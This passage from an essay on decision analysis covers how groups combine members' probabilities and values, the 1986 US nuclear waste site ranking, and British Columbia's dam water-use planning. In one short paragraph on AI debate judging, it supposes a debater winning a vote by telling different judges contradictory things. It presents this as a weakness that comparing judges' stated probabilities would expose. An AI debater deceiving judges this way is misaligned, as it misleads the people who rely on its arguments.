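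Overruling people who all want the same thing can still seem presumptuous. Mongin replies that the Pareto principle is easy to confuse with democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. A unanimous vote might give a government the right to build the bridge without showing that the bridge would be good for anyone. An analyst can accept the voters' authority and still tell them that they support the bridge because they expect incompatible things.

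Mongin also extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group supports the bridge because it wants the old way of life to end, and puts up with the poor becoming more comfortable. The other wants to help the poor and regrets that the old way of life will be lost. He thinks their agreement is spurious too. This claim is harder to accept, because most political coalitions contain people who want different things from the same law.

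Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish differences in belief from differences in taste. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, they can trade fruit and both be better off, and nobody has a reason to stop them. Two people who bet against each other on the price of oil also both expect to gain, but only because they disagree about how likely a high price is, and their probabilities can't both be right. This seems a better distinction, because more evidence could lead Ann or Bob to withdraw their support for the policy but wouldn't show that someone was wrong to like apples.

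An analyst can't tell whether an agreement is spurious without knowing what people believe, and choices alone may reveal little about their beliefs, as with Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that this could make someone more cautious about Pareto principles, since an agreement might be spurious without anyone noticing. It could also lead a strict behaviourist to reject the idea of spurious unanimity and return to the full Pareto principle. The behaviourist's position is less attractive when people can state their probabilities and explain them.

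### Respecting only some agreements

If the full Pareto principle is too strong, a group could apply it only to agreements that don't depend on contradictory beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) worked out one way to do this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both want to fight, but they would not if they had similar beliefs.

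Their restricted principle requires the group to be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, but only if the members agree on how likely each possible result of the options is. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a group that maximises expected utility satisfies this condition exactly when its utilities and its probabilities are each a weighted sum of its members'. This result vindicates the natural plan, but it means letting the group overrule Ann and Bob. Howard Raiffa had reached a similar view in 1968. He imagined experts who all preferred one option although their average probabilities and average utilities favoured another, and he thought it better to follow the averages.

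The theorem allows weights of zero, so excluding a dictator takes further conditions. It also makes the group adopt any probability that everyone shares, and Mongin had already given an example where this is a mistake. Suppose an urn has 10 white balls and 90 black ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, since the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, any average is also 10%. But the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Averaging misses this because each person has only half of the evidence, and the conclusion depends on both halves.

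Mongin and Marcus Pivato later named this problem "complementary ignorance", and *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) repeats it as an objection to the restricted principle. Communication can solve the problem, because if the two people in the urn example hear each other's answers, both will realise what happened and change their estimates. In a related case from Dietrich, everyone agrees that Brexit will harm the British economy, but some believe it because the government's advisers said so and they trust the advisers, while others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken.

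Dietrich objects to averaging probabilities mainly because the result depends on whether the group averages before or after it receives new evidence. In his version of the duel, the second man doesn't mind dying, and the group's average utilities imply that it should favour a duel only if the first man has more than an 80% chance of winning. The group's average probabilities for the three possibilities are 50% that the first man is stronger, 10% that the second is stronger, and 40% that the second has a better weapon. Then everyone learns that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. If the group updates its average probabilities, the first man's chance of winning rises to 50/60, or 83%, and the group favours the duel. But if each man updates his own probabilities first, they arrive at 94% and 50%, which average 72%, and the group opposes the duel.

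A geometric average avoids this. For two people with equal influence, the analyst multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The first man's chance is then just over 80%, whichever step comes first. Suppose there are three or more states, and a group updates consistently, responds smoothly to its members' views, and respects their agreements when they share all their probabilities. Dietrich proved that such a group has to combine probabilities geometrically and utilities by a weighted sum.

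That last condition protects very few agreements. Suppose two experts both give a flood an 18% chance. One gives a dry year 80% and a normal year 2%, and the other reverses those figures. The geometric average puts the chance of a flood at 42%. If the analyst had treated dry and normal years as a single state, the answer would have been 18%. Ordinary averaging gives 18% either way. Dietrich accepts this advantage of ordinary averaging in principle, but replies that people's own probabilities tend to change when someone divides the possibilities differently.

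The choice between the two kinds of average makes no difference for Ann and Bob, since both give S a probability of 0.5. *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), an earlier draft of the 2024 paper, questions whether one theorem should settle how to combine both probabilities and utilities. How a group should form its beliefs is a question about knowledge, while how it should weigh its members' interests is a question of ethics. Treating these questions separately fits decision analysis well, because an analyst may have good reasons to weight experts' probabilities by their track records but no reason to weight citizens' interests that way.

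Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler take a more modest approach, which doesn't require the group to have its own probabilities or utilities. Their No-Betting-Pareto test counts a unanimous preference only if everyone involved would hold it under some single set of probabilities. Ann and Bob's agreement fails the test because Ann favours the policy only if the chance of S is above five-sixths, and Bob only if it is below one-sixth. But suppose an entrepreneur thinks her company has a 90% chance of success, and an investor who thinks it has a 30% chance agrees to fund it for half of the profit. Their agreement passes because both would still want the deal if the investor shared her belief. An analyst can apply the test without finding out people's beliefs, using only what they value.

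But the shared belief doesn't have to be plausible to anyone. In one of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Abigail and Bart can each keep two units of income or join a venture. The venture pays Abigail three and Bart nothing in the first state, Abigail nothing and Bart three in the second, and both of them four in the third. Abigail is certain that the first state will occur, and Bart is certain that the second will. Their agreement passes the test because both would join if the three states were equally likely, even though both are sure that the third won't happen. Gilboa and colleagues defend this on the grounds that when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and they might all be.

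*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) proposes a stricter test, which a deal passes only if everyone involved benefits by each person's beliefs. Abigail and Bart's venture fails this test. So does a deal in which an entrepreneur, Ada, would work sixteen hours a day for three years on a company she thinks is 90% likely to succeed. Her investor puts the chance at 30%, which is high enough for him to invest, but at those odds he would advise his own daughter not to take Ada's side of the deal. It isn't obvious that his doubts should count against a choice that is mostly about Ada's own life.

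Both tests can show that an agreement deserves no special respect, but not what to do next. For a decision a country must make as a whole, such as whether to use nuclear power, Gilboa and colleagues suggest returning to averaging.

### A panel of judges

Suppose two judges, Hana and Ivo, hear an AI debate on the driverless taxis and then state their probabilities and value weights. Under the earlier rule, a judge with weight w on injuries should permit the taxis if the chance that they are safer than human drivers is above 1.6 − 1/w.

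| | Chance that the taxis are safer | Weight on injuries | Chance required | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 58% | 0.95 | 55% | Permit |
| Ivo | 8% | 0.65 | 6% | Permit |
| Panel, using the averages | 33% | 0.80 | 35% | Wait |

Hana cares a great deal about injuries and thinks the taxis will probably reduce them. Ivo is nearly certain that they won't, but he cares enough about people who can't drive to permit the taxis anyway. Both would permit the taxis, but if we average their probabilities and average their utilities, waiting has a higher expected utility than permitting them.

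Unlike Ann and Bob, these judges both want the taxis to be safe, so they aren't betting against each other. Their agreement passes the No-Betting-Pareto test because both would permit the taxis at Hana's 58%, but it fails the stricter test because at Ivo's 8% Hana should want to wait. If Ivo is right about the facts, she is voting against her own values.

The organiser should report each judge's own ranking beside the combined one, together with the probabilities and weights behind it. If the organiser published only the combined score, which favours making the taxis wait, readers wouldn't learn that both judges wanted to permit them. Publishing only the votes would be just as misleading, because readers would be reassured by a unanimous panel without learning that one of its two members thinks the taxis are almost certainly more dangerous than human drivers. With the full report, readers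 can see that the result depends on the method of combining when every judge ranks the options one way and the panel ranks them the other way.

The conflict also shows where more discussion would help. Two people who heard the same debate and came away with 58% and 8% should explain their reasoning to each other, since each may have noticed something the other missed, like the people with the urn. If they settle on a figure above 55%, both will permit the taxis, and if they settle below 6%, both will wait. Anywhere in between, Hana will wait and Ivo will permit them, and the council will have to resolve a disagreement about values. An organiser can show this before they talk by applying one probability to both sets of weights. At the panel's average of 33%, the judges split, although their own probabilities had led them to the same decision.

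Judges who hear separate debates are easier to exploit. A debater that wanted Ann and Bob's policy to pass could persuade Ann that S was likely and Bob that it was unlikely, and win both votes. If the organiser looked only at the verdicts, the debater would seem to have an unusually strong case. This is harder to do when all the judges hear the same debate, and comparing their stated probabilities afterwards would expose the inconsistency.

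## The choice of US nuclear waste sites, 1986

In 1986 the US Energy Department had to compare possible sites for burying the country's most radioactive waste. It avoided the problem of combining many people's values by asking only four of its own managers for theirs. Otherwise the analysis closely followed the textbook method, with different people answering the questions of fact and the questions of value. The Secretary of Energy then chose three sites for further study, including the one the analysis had ranked last.

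Congress set the procedure in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The Secretary of Energy had to nominate at least five suitable sites for the first repository, a kind of mine 1,000 to 4,000 feet deep, and then recommend three of them to the president for detailed study. Each study meant sinking shafts and testing the rock, at a cost of more than $500 million. Of the five nominated sites, Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah were in salt. Yucca Mountain in Nevada was in tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, and Hanford in Washington State was in basalt, which forms from lava.

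The Department of Energy first ranked the sites in December 1984, using three simple methods. Reviewers objected that two of these had no firm theoretical basis and that the department had not applied the third properly. The department promised a full multi-attribute analysis instead in *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985). It described the separation of knowledge from preferences as perhaps the most important feature of such methods. The policymakers who supplied the preferences would have to consider the values of everyone with a stake in the decision.

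### Six panels and four managers

The Department of Energy (1986) carried out the final analysis in six steps:

1. Set the objectives, and an attribute to measure each one.
2. List the scenarios that could affect the buried waste after the repository closes, with their probabilities.
3. Estimate how each site would perform on each attribute.
4. Elicit utilities and trade-offs between the attributes.
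5. Combine the estimates and the utilities into one score per site.
6. Vary the inputs to see which ones matter.

Six panels of specialists designed the attributes, worked out the scenarios and estimated how the sites would perform. Four senior managers approved the objectives and supplied the utilities and trade-offs. Neither group knew the other's estimates or trade-offs until the analysts combined them. The field offices involved in the repository programme, and their main contractors, took no part in the scoring. But an official from headquarters led every panel, so the specialists and the managers answered to the same department.

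The department's two fundamental objectives for the period after closure were to minimise harm to health in the first 10,000 years and in the following 90,000 years. Nobody can predict where people will live or what they will eat that far ahead, so the specialists' proxy for harm was the amount of radioactive material that would escape, as a fraction of the legal limit. They considered what would happen if, for example, a fault moved or someone drilled into the repository. Each panel member scored the sites by secret ballot, the panel discussed the results, and everyone repeated the exercise two weeks later.

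The managers decided that utility should fall in proportion to releases. For the first 10,000 years, a site with no releases scored 100 and a site releasing the legal limit scored 0. To weight this period against the next 90,000 years, they compared imaginary sites. They judged that releasing ten times the limit in the first period was about as bad as releasing a hundred times the limit in the second, which implies weights of 0.53 and 0.47.

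The period before closure had 14 attributes. Eight counted deaths, divided by victim (workers or the public), cause (radiation or something else) and place (at the repository or while the waste was in transit). Four were constructed scales for damage to scenery, damage to historical and archaeological sites, damage to wildlife, and disruption to local communities. The last two were the costs of the repository and of transport.

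The managers treated a worker's death as equivalent to an extra cost of $1 million, and the death of a member of the public as equivalent to $4 million. They equated the worst level of disruption to communities with a cost of $500 million, the worst damage to scenery with $100 million, and the worst damage to wildlife with $30 million.

### Why costs decided the ranking

These were the main results, with the eight kinds of death added together.

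| Site | Expected deaths before closure | Cost | All other harms before closure, in dollars | Utility before closure | Utility after closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 40 | $8.90 billion | $154 million | 75.7 | 99.98 |
| Richton Dome | 39 | $9.97 billion | $203 million | 70.1 | 99.99 |
| Deaf Smith | 44 | $10.62 billion | $193 million | 66.9 | 99.98 |
| Davis Canyon | 44 | $11.64 billion | $300 million | 61.3 | 99.99 |
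| Hanford | 72 | $14.35 billion | $142 million | 48.5 | 99.76 |

("All other harms" includes the deaths, at the managers' values.)

The specialists expected every site to contain the waste extremely well. Hanford's expected releases were about 22 times those of the best salt sites, but only about 0.25% of the legal limit. On the Environmental Protection Agency's assumptions, releases at the limit from a repository of this size would cause about 700 cancer deaths in 10,000 years, so Hanford's would cause fewer than two. The specialists were less sure about the non-salt sites, where releases could reach or exceed the limit on pessimistic assumptions, but they put the probability of such scenarios at a few in a thousand at most.

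Since the sites differed so little after closure, the result depended on the period before closure, and within that period on cost. The largest difference between any two sites on the 12 other attributes was equivalent to $158 million, compared with $5.45 billion for cost. The department explained that it had screened earlier candidates for safety and environmental damage but not for cost, so it had already eliminated most of the sites that would have done badly on the other attributes.

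The overall ranking, from best to worst, was Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome, Deaf Smith, Davis Canyon and Hanford. Multiplying the value of every death by 25 did not change the order, and giving more weight to the period after closure changed it only when that weight passed 0.99. A weight that high means accepting about 370 deaths from cancer before closure to prevent one afterwards. But if the specialists' pessimistic estimates of releases were right, Yucca Mountain would drop out of the top three at a weight that treated one death after closure as equal to about two before it.

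The department had asked the National Academy of Sciences' Board on Radioactive Waste Management to review the method. After seeing it applied to a single site, the board warned in April 1986 that costs would strongly affect, and perhaps control, the ranking before closure. It considered the analysis useful mainly for showing what mattered in the decision, rather than for making it.

### The Secretary's reasons

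In the Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986), Secretary John Herrington chose Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. The choice of Yucca Mountain needed little defence. To justify Hanford, he relied mainly on the department's siting guidelines, which placed costs among the least important considerations. The cost estimates were also very preliminary. With costs left out, Hanford ranked first on the remaining attributes for the period before closure, and he called this ranking "a telling factor".

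He added that Hanford's costs would look much smaller if analysts discounted spending decades away. He was also choosing which sites to study, not where to build, and studying Hanford would cost about the same as studying the others. Under the law, he was to recommend sites in different kinds of rock "to the extent practicable", and Hanford was the only one in basalt.

That left one place for a salt site. Davis Canyon was clearly the worst of the three. Richton Dome scored higher overall than Deaf Smith, but Herrington noted that Deaf Smith usually ranked in the top three across different combinations of attributes, while Richton Dome ranged from first to fourth. This is a weak argument for Deaf Smith, because the combinations overlapped and so counted some attributes several times. The managers had already decided how much each attribute should count when they set the trade-offs.

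A deeper problem with his argument about the guidelines is that they ranked broad categories of concern without considering how much the sites differed in each. Even if safety matters more than costs in general, costs can still be the deciding factor among five sites that are almost equally safe. The Department of Energy's own *Overview of the Decision-Aiding Methodology* had warned against weighting objectives by their general importance. The department also maintained that the managers' trade-offs met the intent of the guidelines. If they did, costs already had the right weight, and if not, someone should have corrected the trade-offs and repeated the calculation.

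Herrington instead gave costs no weight in the comparison that put Hanford first. Hanford's lead over Yucca Mountain was equivalent to only $12 million, and Hanford would cost $5.45 billion more. So on the attributes for the period before closure, Hanford stays first only if a dollar counts for less than about 1/450 of what the managers said, and in the top three only if it counts for less than about 1/70. Even at 1/70, the government should be willing to spend about $290 million to prevent one death among the public, and $36 billion to spare a community the worst level of disruption. Herrington never had to state those figures, though he might have been willing to defend them.

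Hanford's first place also depended on the values the managers assigned to a death. Hanford would be the most dangerous site to build and run, mainly because it needed the most labour and mining is dangerous. It did well when costs were excluded because it was far from scenery and communities that a repository would spoil. If the values for a death were 30% higher, Yucca Mountain would overtake it. If they were slightly more than doubled, Hanford would be fourth, and if they were five times as high, it would be last. The department had tested values five times as high, but reported their effect on the overall ranking, where costs outweighed everything else.

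The guidelines ranked safety after closure first and costs last, and Hanford ranked last of the sites on safety after closure. When the department treated costs as equal for all sites, Herrington's three sites ranked highest only if the period after closure had a weight below about 0.57. Above that, Richton Dome would replace Hanford. A weight of 0.57 corresponds to accepting about five deaths from cancer before closure to prevent one afterwards.

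Herrington's doubts about the estimates are more persuasive. The true cost of a repository could easily be 35% higher or lower than the estimate. If Hanford's cost were at the bottom of its range and the others' costs were as expected, Hanford would narrowly beat Richton Dome and come second. The department thought this very unlikely, since whatever made one repository cheaper would probably make the others cheaper too. Discounting the costs might also have narrowed the gap. But these are disputes about facts, and Herrington could have asked the analysts to recalculate the ranking with discounting.

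### The objections

Washington State went to court over the decision. In November 1986 its voters overwhelmingly backed a referendum that told state officials to keep challenging the selection process. The Washington State Nuclear Waste Board (1987) circulated a report to Congress with a chronology of the objections by then:

- In July, Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision analyst who had advised the Academy's board, expressed serious concerns about the department's value judgments.
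- In October, congressional subcommittees reported that the department had distorted and disregarded its own analysis to support the choice of Hanford.
- In November, Ralph Keeney, who had been a consultant to the department, concluded that Hanford was the least desirable site.
- In December, the state's consultants, Eco Northwest, found that the Secretary's recommendation failed to document its assumptions or its conclusions.

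These summaries come from the state, which was fighting to keep the repository out, and they do not prove its belief that politics explains the choice. According to the state, Keeney argued that Hanford's slight advantage for the environment and local communities did not make up for its much higher costs and greater harm to health. Readers can check this argument against the department's own figures, in which Hanford would cost $5.45 billion more than Yucca Mountain and lead to about 32 more deaths. The managers valued Hanford's advantage for the environment and communities at $48 million.

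### Choosing a set of three

There was a better case for Hanford, but the analysis could not test it. The analysis scored each site as if the department were about to build there. But the department was choosing three sites to study, and would build at one of them after learning more about all three. The three best individual sites may not make the best set. If salt turned out to have an unexpected flaw, for example, a second salt site would be a poor substitute for the first.

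The Department of Energy recognised that the choice was a portfolio problem, but said that a full portfolio analysis would take longer and be harder, and that people rarely did one. It planned to score the sites individually and then check whether the best three made an acceptable set. Herrington's recommendation discussed the advantages of different rocks but gave no probability that a site or a type of rock would prove unsuitable.

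Suppose that each type of rock has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that rules out every site in that rock, and that each site has a further 10% chance of a flaw of its own. If the department studies the top three sites, Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith, it has a 2.1% chance of ending up with nowhere to build. If it studies Hanford instead of Deaf Smith, the chance falls to 0.7%. But Hanford is an expensive site to fall back on if the other two fail. By the department's totals for cost and other harms before closure, the set with Hanford is better if having nowhere to build would be worse than a loss of about $19 billion, which is about $4 billion more than the loss from building at Hanford.

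The probabilities are invented, but someone could use figures like these to defend studying Hanford without ignoring its cost, which would count only in the few cases where the department had to build there. Herrington came close to this argument when he said that he was choosing sites to study. But Hanford's advantages for scenery and communities would also count only if the repository was built there, so this gave him no reason to keep the advantages and drop the costs.

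The department could also have studied Yucca Mountain first and started on the other two sites only if it failed, instead of studying all three at once. With the same probabilities, Yucca Mountain has an 81% chance of proving usable, so this approach would usually have saved about $1 billion, but it would have added years of delay if the site failed. Keeney published an analysis of portfolios of sites in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 1987.

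In December 1987, Congress amended the law and directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain. The analysis had ranked that site first, but this doesn't seem to be why Congress chose it. Weiner and Quiggle, in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, write that no methodical analysis informed the decision, and that it apparently depended on a single attribute, political feasibility. Studying only one site also meant there would be no alternative in a different kind of rock if Yucca Mountain's proved unsuitable. The department applied for a licence to build there in 2008 and tried to withdraw the application in 2010.

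### Fifteen students redraw the utilities

Ruth Weiner and Roger Quiggle wanted to know how much the ranking depended on which managers had supplied the values. They kept the department's ratings of the sites and asked 15 environmental studies students at a university in Washington State to supply new utilities and weights. Three students drew a curve for each attribute, and Weiner and Quiggle averaged the three curves. These are the results for the period before closure.

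| Site | Managers' rank | Students' utility | Students' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 1 | 68.0 | 3 |
| Richton Dome | 2 | 71.3 | 1 |
| Deaf Smith | 3 | 70.3 | 2 |
| Davis Canyon | 4 | 55.8 | 5 |
| Hanford | 5 | 57.7 | 4 |

Yucca Mountain fell from first to third, and Hanford rose from last to fourth, even though the students lived in the state that was fighting to keep the repository out. Weiner and Quiggle found that costs mattered much less to the students than to the managers. Three of the students' cost curves suggested that no cost was too high, because the students who drew them could not imagine a maximum. Weiner and Quiggle conclude that rankings depend strongly on who draws the utility functions. They argue that if the public is to have a say, a representative group of citizens or stakeholders should draw them.

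The experiment is too rough to show what a representative group would have wanted. The participants were fifteen students on an environmental course, who don't represent the American public, and an average of only three people's curves depends heavily on which three people were chosen. Weiner and Quiggle also replaced the department's scales for scenery and historical sites with entirely different ones but kept the ratings that specialists had made on the old scales, and a level 4 on one scale may not mean the same as a level 4 on another. A range effect may also explain some of the reduced influence of costs, if the students drew cost scales that ran far beyond the real estimates and didn't raise the weight on costs to match.

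Even so, the students and the managers ranked the same three sites highest, though in a different order. Hanford was not among them, and in the students' ranking it scored more than ten points below the third-place site. Its place on the list therefore did not follow from either set of values.

### What went wrong

The analysis mostly kept facts separate from values. Specialists did make some value judgments when they wrote the scales for community disruption and damage to scenery, because they decided what would count as serious. But with costs included, everything those scales measured was worth too little to change the ranking of the sites much. There is also no sign that the managers adjusted their trade-offs to favour a particular site, which would have been hard to do without seeing the estimates.

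The choice of whose values to count was a more serious weakness. The department's plan had said that policymakers must consider stakeholders' values, but four of its own managers supplied the value judgments for the whole country. Even if they answered conscientiously, a resident of Washington or Nevada had no reason to accept that the worst disruption to a community was equivalent to $500 million because four officials thought so. The analysis was meant partly to make the decision more credible and help settle conflicts, but by January 1987 Washington State was telling Congress that the process had destroyed the department's credibility.

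Herrington could have done the same thing even with more representative values. The main failure was in how he used the result. He saw the ranking, objected to the weight on costs, and switched to a comparison that left costs out, without saying what trade-off he thought was right. Nobody could check whether his new position was consistent, or whether he would have held it if it had favored a different site. The 1982 law already called for sites in different types of rock, so the department could have included the value of that diversity in the analysis from the start. It could also have asked Herrington whether he accepted the managers' trade-offs before he saw any results.

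Britain handled a similar problem differently. In 2003 the government set up an independent Committee on Radioactive Waste Management to revive a stalled policy. Alec Morton, Mara Airoldi and Lawrence Phillips, who worked on the committee's decision analysis, described the process in a 2009 article. Specialists scored the options, as in the United States, but the committee's members set the weights, after extensive consultation with the public and interested groups. The members who supplied the values therefore also had to write and defend the recommendation. They also compared the options as wholes instead of relying only on the calculation.

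In 2006 the committee recommended burying the waste deep underground, with secure storage until a repository was ready, and its report was well received. Its task was easier in one important way, because it was choosing a disposal method rather than a site, and no community was waiting to learn whether it had been selected. The committee recommended seeking volunteer communities to host the site.

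## Water use planning in British Columbia

British Columbia had more success dividing a public decision between specialists and people with a stake in it. In 1996 the province began reviewing how its public utility, BC Hydro, ran its hydroelectric dams. Specialists estimated how each way of running a dam would affect fish, floods and electricity supplies. Committees of residents, campaigners, officials and members of First Nations (indigenous peoples of Canada) then weighed these effects and recommended a plan.

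### Why the province reviewed its dams

BC Hydro finished most of its dams in the 1960s, under licences with few or no environmental conditions. In 1977 Canada made it illegal to damage fish habitat without federal authorisation, which the older dams didn't have. As Mattison, Nowlan and colleagues explain in *Water for Power, Water for Nature* (2014), a history published by the conservation group WWF-Canada, BC Hydro could not obey this law and stay in business.

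By 1996 the two sides disagreed about basic facts. That May, BC Hydro drained much of the Downton Lake reservoir. The province's special auditor concluded that this had killed many fish, but consultants and BC Hydro later concluded that it hadn't. Another consultant reported that six of ten facilities were breaking the terms of their water licences, while the province and BC Hydro found that only one was. In November the province announced the review, which it called water use planning. The next year, environmental and indigenous groups added to the pressure by complaining to an international commission that Canada was failing to protect fish from the dams.

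The province already had a model to copy. In 1995 it had let BC Hydro build a new power plant at Stave Falls on condition that the utility wrote an operating plan for the nearby Alouette River. BC Hydro formed a committee with residents, interest groups, government agencies and the Katzie First Nation, and the committee reached a consensus.

### How the committees worked

Each river system had its own committee, with 13 members for the Bridge River and 40 for the Coquitlam. BC Hydro organised the meetings but had the same standing as everyone else. Members first agreed on objectives and on performance measures, which are the same thing as attributes. Specialists then estimated how each way of running the dams would score on these measures, and members looked for an option they could all accept.

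The committees only made recommendations, and the comptroller of water rights, a provincial official, made the final decision. James Mattison was comptroller while the committees were working, and his co-author Craig Orr sat on the Coquitlam committee, so their favourable history is partly an account of their own work.

The province compensated BC Hydro for lost electricity by refunding some of its licence fees, up to $50 million a year for the whole programme. BC Hydro therefore had less to lose by agreeing, and the limit ruled out the most expensive options before anyone became attached to them.

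The Government of British Columbia lists 23 completed plans, which took effect between 2004 and 2012. All but one of the committees reached a consensus. Some had an easy choice. For example, Failing and Bemister report in *Finding a New Balance* (2000) that the changes agreed for the Stave River benefited every interest, including fish and electricity.

Planning for the Coquitlam River was much harder because its reservoir also supplies drinking water to the Vancouver area. Members agreed to rank fish and drinking water equal first and electricity third. But they couldn't use this ranking to decide how much water to leave in the river in summer, when fish and people both needed it most. At a 12-hour meeting in October 2001, after two years of work, members blocked every option. They then agreed to gather more data, and in 2003 they settled on an option called "Share the Pain".

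### Two theories about fish

The committee for the Bridge River had to decide how much water to release from Terzaghi Dam. Since 1960 the dam had diverted the upper river to power stations in the next valley, leaving more than three kilometres of riverbed below it dry. In 1991 the federal fisheries department charged BC Hydro with destroying fish habitat there by spilling water during the spawning season. The two sides settled out of court in 1998, and in August 2000 BC Hydro began releasing an average of 3 cubic metres of water per second (m³/s). This was a compromise between their proposals, and nobody knew whether it was a good amount for fish.

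The committee could recommend a fixed release of 1, 3, 6 or 9 m³/s, or an experiment to test several releases for some years each before anyone chose one for the long term. Larger releases cost more because water released at this dam generates no electricity. *Using Expert Judgment and Stakeholder Values to Evaluate Adaptive Management Options* (Failing, Horn and Higgins, 2004) describes how analysts helped the committee choose.

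Biologists had two rival hypotheses. Under "High Good", a larger release would support more fish by covering more of the riverbed. Under "Low Good", releases above about 1 m³/s would make the water too fast, cold and cloudy, and this harm would outweigh the benefit of the extra space.

The analysts consulted two senior fisheries specialists, one from the federal fisheries department and one from BC Hydro, so each side in the old court case supplied an expert. The experts estimated the total weight of young salmon and trout in the river each autumn, a measure that the participants had accepted as a proxy for the health of the river. For each release, under each hypothesis, they gave a median and then their 5th and 95th percentiles. They answered separately at first, then reviewed each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. (Asking for the median first may have made their ranges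 too narrow, because of anchoring.)

With no release, the river held about 640 kg of young fish. One expert was 90% sure that a release of 9 m³/s would bring this to between 900 and 1,700 kg if High Good was true. If Low Good was true, the same expert expected the weight to peak at a release of 1 m³/s and fall steadily at larger releases. The other expert's estimates followed a similar pattern. The top of the first expert's range was less than three times the existing weight, whereas some participants had been imagining a tenfold increase.

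The experts also gave a probability for each hypothesis, and the probability that the experiment would identify it if it was true. The analysts used these probabilities to calculate the value of the experiment's information, in kilograms of fish instead of utility.

The small expected gain surprised some participants. They had implicitly assumed that an experiment would reveal the truth, but an experiment or debate that is sometimes wrong is worth less than a perfect answer. This experiment was especially likely to mislead at high water releases, because fish are hard to count in fast, murky water.

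### Choosing without a combined score

The analysts showed participants a chart of the options with kilograms of fish on one axis and dollars on the other. They decided against a utility function because they thought it was too unwieldy and opaque for such a mixed group.

Of the four fixed releases, 1 m³/s had the highest expected weight of fish, the narrowest range and the lowest cost. Anyone who cared only about fish and money should therefore have preferred it, however much they valued a kilogram of fish, so the comparison didn't require a utility function.

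The experiment was expected to result in a slightly greater weight of fish than any fixed release, but it would cost about $800,000 a year more than releasing 3 m³/s. It also reduced the risk of a bad result. There was a 90% chance of ending up with 800 to 1,400 kg of fish under the experiment, compared with 500 to 1,200 kg under a fixed release of 1 m³/s.

Participants used the chart to improve the experiment. The original design might have skipped 1 m³/s if 6 m³/s did well, so they guaranteed it a trial. They also deferred the trial of 9 m³/s, which was expensive, might harm riverside plants and wildlife, and seemed unlikely to be anyone's final choice. The first three trials would take 11 years, and by then people might know more or want something different. These changes reduced the expected cost of the programme from $4.9 million to $3.5 million. Most participants could have accepted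 a fixed release of 1 or 3 m³/s, but all preferred the experiment.

The committee members may have agreed to the trials for opposite reasons, since believers in High Good and Low Good could each expect the results to prove them right. This is less worrying than Mongin's bridge example, because the committee would get evidence about who was right before anyone chose a long-term release.

Early in the process, the analysts had also asked participants directly how large an increase in fish would justify the cost of a higher release. The answers implied values from $90 to $35,000 per kilogram, and most participants found the question meaningless or even mildly offensive. Later, the participants unanimously rejected the release of 9 m³/s, at an expected cost of $1,400 per kilogram. Anyone who valued a kilogram at $35,000 should have been glad to pay $1,400, unless they were very worried about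 the plants and wildlife. Failing and colleagues concluded that people had lacked the context to answer the first question thoughtfully, and they didn't use the results. A utility function based on those answers would have scored each option precisely without reflecting what the participants wanted.

The case for showing the trade-off in natural units is strong when there are two measures and a handful of options. It is weaker for a decision like the one on the Cheakamus River, where the committee compared 25 options on measures of power, recreation, flooding, fish and other concerns, which is too much for anyone to take in from one chart. Without stated trade-offs, it is also harder to notice someone changing their position to suit a favoured option, as Herrington did with nuclear waste sites. One remedy is to calculate the price a choice implies, such as the $1,400 per kilogram, and ask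 the group whether it accepts that price.

The analysis had other weaknesses. The two experts had worked closely together and thought about the river in similar ways, so their agreement may have understated the uncertainty. Failing and colleagues would have preferred three to five experts. The calculation also assumed that whoever chose the final release would pick the one with the most fish, whatever it cost. If they were unwilling to pay, it would overstate the gain in fish. The experiment also ruled out other habitat improvements because they would have confused its results. Participants worried about this more than anything else, but the analysts never compared the experiment with making those improvements.

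Failing and colleagues had also helped to run the process they were assessing. One of them, Higgins, worked for BC Hydro, as shown on the title page of Sneep and Higgins's *Bridge River Aquatic Monitoring Program* (2004).

### What happened in the river

The experts' judgments could later be checked against the results of 26 years of monitoring on the river, reported in *Adaptive Management of Flows in a Regulated River* (Bradford, Korman and Sneep, 2022).

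| Years | Average release over the year (m³/s) | Average flow in June and July, 10 km below the dam (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 2000–2011 | 3 | 5.9 |
| 2012–2015 | 6 | 17.9 |
| 2016–2018 | About 20 | 74.6 |
| 2019–2021 | 6 | 20.3 |

The committee planned to test releases of 3, 1 and 6 m³/s for four years each, but the first trial lasted 11 years. A working group from BC Hydro, the government agencies and the St'át'imc Nation, whose territory includes the river, then recommended moving to 6 m³/s. Nobody has tested 1 m³/s, the release that looked best in the original analysis. The trial at about 20 m³/s happened because equipment problems forced BC Hydro to release far more water than intended.

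The total weight of young fish was highest at 3 m³/s, the lowest release tested, and fell as releases increased. The experts had thought Low Good more likely, and the results fit it better than High Good. But the weight fell more slowly than they had predicted, and declined clearly only at about 20 m³/s, more than twice the largest release they had considered. Releasing 3 m³/s was better than releasing nothing, mainly because fish quickly moved into the stretch that had been dry. Further downstream, the first release made little difference to the total number of fish.

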